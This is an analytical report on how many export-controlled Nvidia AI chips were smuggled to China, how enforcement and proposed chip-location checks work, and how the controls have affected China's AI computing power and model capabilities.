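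For the first, Epoch listed the diversions that prosecutors or journalists had reported in 2024 and 2025. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Supermicro case, with about 141,000 H100-equivalents, and the Megaspeed case, with about 111,000, make up 89 percent of the H100-equivalent total.

The Megaspeed figure is the difference between two counts. According to Bloomberg, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage or at other sites.

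Epoch then made three corrections:

- **Arrival in China.** It assumed that between half and all of the Supermicro servers got there, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. The Supermicro indictment says explicitly only that $510 million worth of servers arrived.
- **Accuracy of the reports.** It reduced the total by about 20 percent because some allegations may be false or exaggerated.
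- **Undetected smuggling.** It assumed that the known cases make up about a quarter of all diversion. This could be as low as 10 percent or as high as 80 percent, though a note in the study puts the upper end at 60.

The result is a median of 530,000, with a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

A rough calculation shows how much the estimate depends on the last correction, for the share of smuggled chips that appear in known cases. If three-quarters of the Supermicro servers and half of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China, and the smaller cases count in full, the known cases add up to about 191,000 H100-equivalents. Reducing that by 20 percent leaves 153,000. If those are a quarter of the true total, the total is about 610,000. If they are 10 percent, it is 1.5 million, and if they are 80 percent, it is 191,000. The last two results are close to the ends of Epoch's range, so nearly all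 the uncertainty comes from this share, which nobody has measured.

Epoch based its detection rate partly on tax evasion, where the authorities catch about 25 percent, and corporate fraud, where they catch about 33 percent. It expected a higher rate than for drug smuggling, because investigators who catch one chip smuggler can often find that person's earlier deals in company records. This is reasonable, but large schemes are probably easier to detect than small ones. If investigators have found only a quarter of the smuggling, the unreported remainder should be the equivalent of about three more Supermicro cases. Some of it may be under investigation, since a long time passed between BIS's hold on shipments to Supermicro's customer and the indictment.

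The estimate also depends heavily on how many of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China. In the rough calculation, the total falls to about 430,000 if none did and rises to about 790,000 if all did.

### Counting the dealers

Epoch's second method starts with dealers in China, who advertise because selling the chips is legal there. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11.

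Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year. It assumed there were 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year for most of the period. It raised the upper limit to 40,000 for the months in 2025 when Washington was blocking sales of Nvidia's H20, because one dealer reportedly sold almost $400 million worth of chips then. It also assumed that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such dealers, and raised the total to include chips that buyers smuggle in for themselves.

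This method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. It doesn't require guessing how many smugglers the authorities catch, but it relies on what dealers tell reporters. Dealers may exaggerate to attract customers. They may also sell to each other, so the same chip may be counted more than once.

To combine the methods, Epoch ran each calculation many times with random values from its ranges, then took weighted averages of pairs of results, with more weight on the known cases. Averaging narrows the combined range because a very low result from one method rarely coincides with a very low result from the other. The combined range therefore starts at 290,000, although the separate methods allow for 180,000 and 230,000.

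The two methods share some evidence, so their errors may be related, which weakens the case for the narrower range. Five of the cases appear in both lists, and the chips that the Financial Times found on sale may include some from the Supermicro case. Epoch also writes that the true total is almost certainly above 300,000, which is hard to reconcile with its first method, whose 90 percent range includes 180,000. A more cautious low end is 180,000.

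### The CNAS estimate

CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China in 2024, the only year it covered, with a median estimate of about 140,000. Its researchers, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, modeled the shell company and cloud company routes separately. They estimated the number of front companies and the size of their orders from news reports where possible, and otherwise relied on judgment.

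Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Listings that gave the seller's stock averaged about 1,200 chips for complete servers and 400 for separate cards. This implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. They call these data patchy and probably unreliable, because a seller can list chips that it doesn't have and two sellers can list the same chips. A Chinese startup founder had separately estimated that China had more than 100,000 H100s, but gave reporters no way to check.

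### Customs records

Two other estimates use trade statistics, which don't depend on what smugglers or prosecutors say. Most international shipments appear in the records of two countries, so a researcher can compare one country's recorded exports with the other's recorded imports.

*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI, September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap of $3.2 billion.

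Smuggling could cause such a gap because the exporter may misdeclare the servers to get them out of Malaysia, while the importer can describe them truthfully because China doesn't ban them. In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers found 72 servers with AI chips falsely declared as computer components in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). In October they found more servers, worth $12.2 million, falsely declared as electrical components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

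However, such gaps also have innocent causes. A country may leave goods out of its export figures if they only pass through a free trade zone. Import values usually include freight and insurance, while export values don't. Countries may also disagree about where a shipment came from.

That last problem affects a comparison by Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis. They found that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan to China as Taiwan does. They explain that China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it ships the product. A Taiwanese server that goes to China through Malaysia therefore counts as Taiwanese in China's records and as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. The ratio shows that many servers reach China indirectly, but it doesn't show that anyone broke the law.

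A more serious problem is that the customs category for servers includes ordinary ones, which companies may sell to China without a license. Nanos and colleagues try to distinguish AI servers from ordinary ones by price. They divide the value of the servers from Malaysia and Indonesia by the number of units and get an average of $350,000 to $450,000, which they say only AI hardware can explain.

If an ordinary server costs $10,000 and an AI server costs $500,000, an average of $400,000 would require about 80 percent of the units, and more than 99 percent of the value, to be AI servers. The October seizure is consistent with that average. It consisted of 30 servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*, so each was worth about $407,000. The 72 servers seized in June were worth only about $180,000 each, so a lower average price would not rule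 out AI chips.

The sharp rise in the average price in 2026 is fairly strong evidence that AI servers were reaching China through Malaysia that year. Licensed H200s can't easily explain the rise, because BIS's policy covers only chips sent from the United States. But the rise is weak evidence about Juniewicz's $3.2 billion gap, which is from 2024 and 2025. If half of that gap was ordinary servers, the estimate of smuggled AI servers would fall by half.

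Nanos and colleagues also believe that the United States is the largest source of chips sent on to China. This is hard to test with customs records for 2026, because licensed H200s took the same route. Legal chips in Hong Kong complicate the records further. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage there, waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. The 600,000 figure needs confirmation, because at $30,000 each the chips would be worth $18 billion, far more than the $2.4 billion of licensed chips that Nvidia sold China in its autumn quarter.

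Customs records can also miss smuggling. If smugglers lie to customs in both countries, neither country's server statistics include the servers, and there is no gap to find. A gap of this size would also be easy to hide in Malaysia's total trade. Taiwan sent Malaysia $1.87 billion of computers in March 2025, up from $3.4 million two years earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. At that rate, $3.2 billion is less than two months of shipments, and the rest could have stayed in Malaysian data centers.

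### SemiAnalysis's estimate in gigawatts

Nanos and colleagues also estimate that, in total, restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity have ended up in China. They compare the number of chips that leave the factories with the number they can find in data centers outside China, and conclude that much of the difference went to China.

They track the industry closely but rely partly on private data that outsiders can't check. As in the Megaspeed count, chips in warehouses or unannounced data centers can look like chips in China. They don't give a range or say how many of the chips arrived each year.

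### The estimates on one scale

Converting these figures to H100-equivalents takes several assumptions:

- **Chips.** Epoch compares chips by their speed at 8-bit arithmetic. An A100 counts as about 0.3 of an H100, an H200 as 1 and a B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, as about 2.5.
- **Dollars.** The Supermicro servers cost about $17,700 per H100-equivalent, because many contained B200s. In another case, 5,600 H100s cost $25,000 each. On the black market, one buyer paid $50,000 for each of 2,400 H100s. The table uses the lowest and highest of these prices.
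- **Gigawatts.** With its share of the server, an H100 draws up to about 1.3 kilowatts and a B200 about 1.8. The table leaves out cooling and assumes either all H100s or all B200s.

| Source | Coverage | Published figure | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | About 140,000 chips | About 103,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million, median 660,000 | The same |
| Juniewicz | Malaysia only, 2024 and 2025 | $3.2 billion | 64,000 to 181,000 |
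| Nanos and colleagues, trade records | 2026 | At least $11 billion | 220,000 to 620,000 |
| Nanos and colleagues, total | Up to December 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts | 1.15 to 2.1 million |

The conversion from gigawatts is the least certain. If the 1.5 gigawatts includes cooling that adds a third to the power, the low end falls to about 870,000. If it includes only the chips' rated power (700 watts for an H100 and 1,000 for a B200), the high end rises to 3.75 million.

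The estimates are more consistent than they appear from their headline figures. For 2024, Epoch's median is 159,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 103,000 for CNAS, mostly because CNAS assumes more of the older A100s. The numbers of chips are much closer, at 169,000 for Epoch and 136,000 for CNAS. The Malaysian gap would account for a tenth to a quarter of Epoch's median for the two years, which is plausible for one of several countries on the smuggling routes.

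SemiAnalysis's total looks much higher than Epoch's partly because it covers another year. Epoch's median for 2025 alone is 480,000. If smugglers had kept up that rate through 2026, the total would have reached about 1.14 million, almost the same as 1.5 gigawatts of H100s. Nobody knows whether they did, but Epoch thought the exposure of several large operations might slow them down.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the estimates are not independent. Epoch took its dealer numbers for 2024 and most of its sales range from CNAS, and Grunewald and Fist both commented on Epoch's draft. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, estimated 312,000 H100-equivalents for 2025 by projecting the CNAS figure forward. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips for 2024 and 2025, which is probably Epoch's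 count of 466,000 restated. The customs records are the best independent check, but they cover only part of the trade.

The evidence supports a total of at least 180,000 leaked H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and probably several hundred thousand, but it isn't enough to choose between 400,000 and 900,000.

### The leak compared with China's computing power

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips, equivalent to 660,000 H100s, would have made up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025. China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories, so the smuggled chips would have increased its total by about 55 percent. Their share of the total would be about 19 percent at the low end of Epoch's range and about 57 percent at the high end.

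Smuggled chips may have given China far more computing power than the H20s Nvidia sold there legally. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the April 2025 restriction, but their combined computing power equaled that of only about 220,000 H100s. This measure understates the H20's value for running trained models.

CNAS allowed for this in its figures for 2024. It estimated that smuggled chips made up about 10 percent of the computing power China acquired that year for training models, but only 6 percent of the computing power for running them. Both estimates were very uncertain, with ranges of 1 to 40 percent for training and 1 to 30 percent for running models.

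The share also depends on how one counts Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of China's AI computing power, but only by the chips' rated speed, which may be higher than their speed in practice. If so, smuggled Nvidia chips do a larger share of the computing than these figures indicate. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* introduces another way to check the total, which is to estimate how many chips Chinese companies would need to train their models and serve their users.

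The total number of smuggled chips can exaggerate what smuggling makes possible, because many of the chips are in small lots. A buyer can't connect chips in different offices into one training cluster. Some dealers sold a few dozen a month, and one told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. Nvidia argued in 2025 that building data centers from smuggled products was "a losing proposition". Buyers may also have trouble getting repairs and technical support.

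But some lots were large. At the average price in the Supermicro case, the $510 million of servers that allegedly reached China in April and May 2025 would have contained about 16,000 chips, many of them more powerful than an H100. If one company had bought them all, it could have completed the 65-day training run described at the beginning in fewer days.

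## Enforcement: checks, prosecutions and chip location

No single agency follows a chip from the factory to the data center. The seller checks the buyer before shipping, customs officers can stop the goods at a border, BIS can visit the buyer afterwards, and the Justice Department can prosecute. The seller therefore does most of the checking, but also has the strongest commercial reason to complete the sale.

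### What the seller must check

Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that BIS publishes a list of warning signs, and a seller who sees one must ask questions before going ahead. The signs include an order that doesn't fit the buyer's stated needs and equipment that wouldn't work at the stated site. The seller also may not "self-blind", for example by telling its sales staff to discourage customers from talking about how they will use the chips. Senators cited this guidance in a 2026 letter about Nvidia and Supermicro, published by the Senate Banking Committee, and added that self-blinding would count against a company in an enforcement case.

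Nvidia sells some chips directly to large customers, but others go through server makers, a few big distributors and many small resellers. Nvidia and the server makers aren't responsible for what a reseller does unless they have "knowledge" that it intends to divert the chips. The reseller is responsible, even if it is a foreign company that has never dealt with the United States. BIS can fine such a company on its own authority, but an arrest abroad usually requires the Justice Department to seek extradition.

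Blanket controls usually require less proof to enforce than controls on military use. When a license requirement applies to a whole country, BIS can generally impose a civil penalty for an unlicensed shipment without proving what the seller knew. Under a control on military use, it normally has to show that the seller knew or had reason to know about the use.

### BIS inspections

BIS enforces the rules for every kind of civilian and dual-use export, and in 2024 it had fewer than 600 employees and about a dozen export control officers posted abroad. In fiscal 2023 it carried out roughly 1,500 end-use checks, in which officials visit a buyer to see whether the goods are there and what they are for. That year one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

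Congress gave BIS about $191 million for fiscal 2025 and $235 million for 2026, and the administration has asked for $450 million for 2027. Avellar and Grunewald think even $450 million would be too little for the agency's work. David Peters, who runs export enforcement at the Commerce Department, told Congress in February 2026 that the government was doing more to stop chip smuggling, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

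American officers need the Chinese commerce ministry's cooperation to visit a buyer in China. If Beijing delays a check for too long, BIS can put the buyer on its Unverified List, which limits what the buyer can receive, and can later add it to the Entity List.

Large data centers are hard to inspect in full. An inspector reading one serial number a minute would need 179 eight-hour days to read 86,000, roughly the number of processors that Nvidia counted at Megaspeed's sites. Checking a random sample is much faster. If a tenth of the chips at a site are missing, a sample of 30 serial numbers has a 96 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 1 percent are missing, the chance falls to 26 percent, and the inspector would need a sample of about 300 for a 95 percent chance.

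Inspecting a sample of chips works only if the inspector knows which chips should be there. BIS has export filings, which record what a company has received, but its ordinary rules don't require buyers to keep a current inventory.

Avellar and Grunewald also describe a cheaper check. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and ask the owner to send those chips to the nearest American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. This would disrupt a data center very little, because data centers already replace broken chips. One American center replaced about 0.45 percent of its 1,056 A100s and H100s a year.

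Meeting the deadline doesn't prove much by itself, since a courier can fly a chip from Shenzhen to Singapore in an afternoon. But a smuggler who has sold the chips to strangers can't easily get one back. BIS would need a registry of chip owners to run these checks, which it doesn't have.

### Criminal and civil cases

The Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper on 8 December 2025. A Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty that October to exporting or trying to export H100 and H200 chips with false shipping papers. Senator Elizabeth Warren gave the chips' value as $160 million in a June 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee. The shipments ran from October 2024 to May 2025, so the public learned of them about 14 months after they began. Prosecutors also charged two other men, alleging that one had workers relabel Nvidia chips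 with the name of a made-up company. The government seized more than $50 million in chips and cash.

On the day of the announcement, President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China. Hsu's shipments were still illegal because he had no license and had lied about the destination. But it is harder to persuade a jury or a foreign government that a chip is dangerous when the US government is preparing to allow sales of the same model to China.

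In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three men in the $2.5 billion Supermicro case, about ten months after the alleged deliveries to China in April and May 2025. According to Avellar and Grunewald's summary of the indictment, the men prepared for inspections by setting up non-working replica servers to stand in for machines already in China. They allegedly put manufacturer's labels and serial number stickers on the replicas. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. The indictment did not name Supermicro as a defendant.

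If the allegations are true, an inspector who only read labels would have approved the site. Avellar and Grunewald recommend switching the machines on, checking the stickers for tampering and comparing the people present with a list of names sent in advance. A working chip can also prove its identity with a secret key stored in the silicon, which can't be faked with a sticker.

Federal agents arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a server business in California, on 1 October 2026. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), an engineering paper on locating chips, summarizes the indictment, which alleges that more than $300 million worth of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork about who would use them. Some servers contained A100s and H100s, and others gaming cards.

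The longest delay was in an earlier California case, where charges came almost three years after the alleged smuggling began. In August 2025 prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals with sending Nvidia chips to China through freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia from October 2022, the month the first chip rule took effect, until July 2025. Rajaraman and colleagues observe that in all these cases investigators worked backwards from shipping and payment records.

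Civil enforcement can be slower still. Cadence, an American maker of chip design software, sold its products to the National University of Defense Technology under another name for about six years after BIS put the university on the Entity List in 2015. In July 2025 the company agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million in criminal and civil penalties. This came ten years after the first sales, even though the control was a narrow one on a single military university and the seller was a large company with lawyers and a compliance department. The penalty may still deter other companies.

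### The Megaspeed inquiry

The investigation of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, began in 2024 and was still open in late November 2026. In an October 2025 letter to the commerce secretary, Senator Tom Cotton described Megaspeed as a spin-off of 7Road, a cloud company owned by the Chinese government (Cotton, 2025).

The government said little in public until Megaspeed became part of the scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. On 17 November 2026 the Commerce and Justice departments published a timeline. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), the timeline shows that investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month. American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed that June and interviewed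 Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

On 23 November BIS added Megaspeed and several related companies to the Entity List, along with a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba. They now need a license for everything subject to the EAR, and BIS reviews applications under a presumption of denial. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS didn't state in the rule that any diversion took place.

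Megaspeed says its business is lawful. It has hired an American law firm to count all its processors, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The count could help explain the roughly 50,000 chips missing from Nvidia's own count, but Megaspeed is paying for it. Singapore is investigating whether Megaspeed broke its laws. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the authorities had earlier questioned Alice Huang and released her because they had no basis to prosecute, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

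Seventeen months passed between the inspection and the listing. BIS doesn't need proof of a crime to list a company, so the standard of evidence can't explain all of the delay. Investigators may have wanted to avoid alarming suspects, and diplomacy may also have played a part, as Trump suggested. The delay probably mattered less than it seems because Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed, although Megaspeed could still have bought from resellers.

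### How TSMC's chips reached Huawei

While smugglers move finished chips across borders, Huawei found a way to get chips that no one had recorded as AI chips. TSMC had stopped making processors for Huawei in 2020 because of the foreign direct product rule, but in October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a die made by TSMC.

TSMC had made matching dies for Sophgo, a lesser-known Chinese chip designer not on the Entity List, and stopped supplying it. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China later wrote that TSMC's exports to outside designers had allowed Huawei to obtain millions of dies. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security added 14 Sophgo-related companies in China and two in Singapore to the Entity List.

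A foundry receives a file of shapes to print on silicon and the customer's account of what the chip is for. It doesn't see what happens after delivery, when another company may combine the die with memory and other dies to make a much more capable product. TSMC's customer therefore only had to misidentify the real buyer or misdescribe the chip.

BIS responded in January 2025 with the foundry rule, which requires foundries to presume that an advanced chip is controlled unless it meets one of the rule's conditions for clearance. One condition concerns the chip's designer, whom BIS can approve after a review. Designers based in Taiwan and certain allied countries had "authorized" status for a time without a full review. Other conditions concern who packages the chip and how many transistors it has, since the packager can count the dies that go into the final product.

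Foundries must also vet new customers and send BIS quarterly reports about some of them. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, designers would eventually have to apply to keep their authorized status, and would lose it if BIS did not approve them within 180 days of their application. The change was due in April 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) postponed it to the end of December.

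After BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it was unclear for a while whether foundries still had to follow the foundry rule. Some readers thought the decision might also cover the parts of the foundry rule that depended on the Diffusion Rule, and the House committee's chairman asked BIS to confirm that it did not. BIS has since amended the foundry rule twice, which strongly suggests that it is in force.

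In November 2026 BIS cut back these routes, including for designers in Singapore, where it had listed two of the Sophgo-related companies. Designers there can no longer rely as easily on a packager's assurance and will more often need BIS review. But the routes depend on where a designer and its parent are based, so a Chinese company that hides its ownership of a designer in Taiwan or Japan could still look like a trusted customer. The extra review also applies to honest designers in Singapore and Malaysia.

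### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip in a data center could report its location without an inspector's visit. The method relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber.

A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the landmark measures the time. The signal has to travel both ways, so:

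maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometers away. It may be much closer, because routers and indirect cables also add delay. An operator can make a chip look farther away by slowing the reply, but can't make it look closer than the speed of light allows, unless someone has copied the key or taken over the landmark.

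Whether a reply time rules out China depends on where the landmark is. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip that replies to a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds cannot be on Hainan or the Chinese mainland. The southern tip of China's Yunnan province is only about 830 kilometers from Bangkok, so the same reply time to a landmark in Bangkok would not rule out China. The verifier would have to lower the limit to about 8 milliseconds or use more landmarks.

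A chip at its declared location sometimes replies slowly because the network is busy. If the verifier sets the time limit at the fastest reply it has seen, it will constantly reject chips that are where they should be. If it allows more time, a smuggler can use a fast private cable to hide the extra distance. Rajaraman and colleagues calculate that each extra millisecond hides about 100 kilometers of cable. If replies from the declared location normally take 3 milliseconds and the verifier accepts anything under 30, a chip up to 2,700 kilometers farther away could pass.

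Verifying chip location would cost little. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. The highest annual estimate is about the value of the 30 servers that Malaysian customs seized in October 2026. Researchers have already built a rough version of the system for the H100.

A delay check works only while the chip is installed and online, so it can't locate a chip in a warehouse or on a plane, and whoever holds a diverted chip can keep it from responding. The main warning sign is therefore a missing response, which means little unless BIS knows which chips should be responding. The check also doesn't identify the user. A processor in Kuala Lumpur returns the same result whether a Malaysian hospital is using it or a Chinese weapons designer is renting it. So location checks are far more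 useful for enforcing controls that target a country than controls that target a particular harm.

### Software reports and on-chip mechanisms

Nvidia offers optional software that lets data center operators monitor their chips, and it has confirmed that it is developing a feature that estimates a chip's location from signal delays to Nvidia's servers. The feature will reportedly come first to Blackwell chips. An operator can use it to find out whether someone has moved its equipment. It is less useful when the operator is the smuggler, because whoever installs the software can also switch it off, as Rajaraman and colleagues note.

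Their own proposal puts the check inside the chip package, where the operator can't easily remove it. Each package would have a 5G radio that connects to a base station run by a licensed phone company. Timing the reply inside the package excludes delays from the server and the wider internet. In their simulations, honest replies varied by only 2.6 milliseconds, about the delay that 260 kilometers of cable would add, and the verifier rejected every reply from a chip 300 kilometers away. With an ordinary 5G connection, the verifier rejected every reply only when the chip was at least 2,000 kilometers away.

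Each successful check would also give the chip a short "lease" to keep computing, and it would stop when the lease ran out. A compliant chip would fail about one check in a thousand by chance, so the verifier would raise an alarm only after nine failures in the last thousand checks. If failures were independent, this rule would wrongly flag a compliant chip in about one in a million sets of a thousand checks.

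These results come from simulations of one chip using an otherwise idle base station. A real site might have thousands of chips, and Rajaraman and colleagues have not simulated some important parts of the design, including the check that the base station is genuine. The design would also need new hardware, so it could not locate chips already sold.

| Check | What it can prove | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
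| Export and shipping documents | Who declared what, and where the goods were supposed to go | Forged papers, front companies |
| Visit by an inspector | That working chips were on site that day | Replicas, advance warning, no inventory to compare |
| Live video | The same, with less certainty | Staged scenes or AI-generated video |
| Software installed by the operator | Where a cooperative owner's chips are | The operator disables or alters it |
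| Signed reply timed by landmarks | That a chip holding the key is within a certain distance | Too much allowed delay, stolen keys, chips kept offline |
| Radio and lease inside the package | That the chip is near an approved base station, or isn't running | Physical tampering, false alarms, jamming; needs new chips |

Avellar and Grunewald recommend using several of these checks together. A delay check could cover every chip cheaply, and BIS could send its few officers to suspicious sites. Each check would make smuggling more expensive, even if a skilled smuggler could evade it.

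### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require checks of this kind. The Chip Security Act passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for a group of chip bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Negotiators then included the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act in the annual defense bill, whose text they released on 8 December. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that both houses still had to vote on the bill and that Bloomberg expected them to do so within days.

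The committee's version gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on controlled chips sent abroad, but doesn't specify which one. The department could choose location checks by signal, inspections, or statements from the companies. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a self-described non-expert, points out that the bill refers to "periodic" inspections, which a buyer could prepare for, and doesn't require random ones. That reading is fair, and the replica servers in the Supermicro indictment show why the difference matters. If the department chose company statements, the law would add little to the paperwork that smugglers already forge.

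The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to questions about it.

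The security objection is that any remote function in a chip gives hackers something to attack. Nvidia argued in 2025 that secret access or a "kill switch" would endanger everyone who relies on its products. The objection is strong against the lease system, because anyone who jammed the radio or stole the verifier's key could shut down a data center. It is much weaker against a simple delay check, which can only make the chip sign a number.

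Privacy depends on how precise the check is and who keeps the records. A landmark can show only that a chip is within a few hundred kilometers, which is less than an inspector learns on a visit. A registry of every chip and its owner would reveal more, including how much computing power each company has. Gaming cards are the most sensitive case because some exceed the control threshold and the owner may be a private person at home. Rajaraman and colleagues leave such cards out of their design.

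Chinese distrust is harder to resolve with better engineering. When China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over supposed security risks in the H20, it cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back doors. A location check on a chip sold legally to Shanghai would serve little purpose, since the chip is already in China. But Chinese buyers can't easily verify that a chip does only what its maker says, and customers in other countries may have the same worry about a processor that reports to a foreign government.

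## What the controls have done to China's AI and chip industries

The controls could reduce China's computing power, hold back its AI models or slow its chip factories, and any of these could happen without the others. In 2026 China had roughly a tenth of the world's AI computing power. Its best downloadable models were three to seven months behind the best American ones, depending on the test. Huawei, its leading chip designer, was on course to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

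### How much computing power China has

In the spring of 2026, ChinaTalk added up the chips that Chinese companies had bought, made, smuggled in or could use over a network. The total was about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure is between 1.8 and 4.8 million.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
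| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

Huawei made about 700,000 of the 904,000 Chinese H100-equivalents. Legal imports look small by this measure because most were Nvidia's H20s, which are slow at arithmetic. The smuggling figure is lower than Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000.

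The rental figure is the least certain. It comes from reports about particular data centers, especially a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia, plus an allowance for undiscovered ones. Rented capacity is also the part of the total that the November 2026 rule on remote access puts at risk.

A reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to a Chinese official's speech as a possible check on the other rows. The official said China had 1.59 million petaflops of AI computing power at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). If the figure refers to 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million in the first three rows. If it refers to 8-bit operations, it equals only about 800,000 H100s.

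ChinaTalk compares its total with a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, which gives China about 14 percent, or 9 percent without the rented chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records and Chinese production that, since 2022, about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in China and 72 percent in the United States.

China's share of the world's AI computing power may now be falling even though its stock is growing. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the world stock in ChinaTalk's comparison. To keep a 9 percent share, China would have to add at least 2 million. Huawei's expected output of 880,000 is less than half of that, and the rest would have to come from other Chinese designers, licensed imports and smuggling.

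China's chips are also less concentrated. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents, up from 19,000 in early 2026. That is 7 percent of the computing power of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If all its buildings worked as one machine at the chips' rated speed, Horinger would need about 13 days to complete the 65-day training run described at the beginning, while Colossus 2 would need about one. China therefore has enough computing power for a run of that size, but far less than its American rivals have for larger runs, experiments and serving users.

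### The gap between Chinese and American models

Most of the recent measures compare open-weight models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. In late 2026 the two comparisons give nearly the same result, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American.

| Measure | Compared by | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index, general ability | Raschka | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
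| Epoch Capabilities Index, general ability | Epoch AI | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of task a model can complete | Mozilla | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Cyber ability | AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber ability | Barry | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

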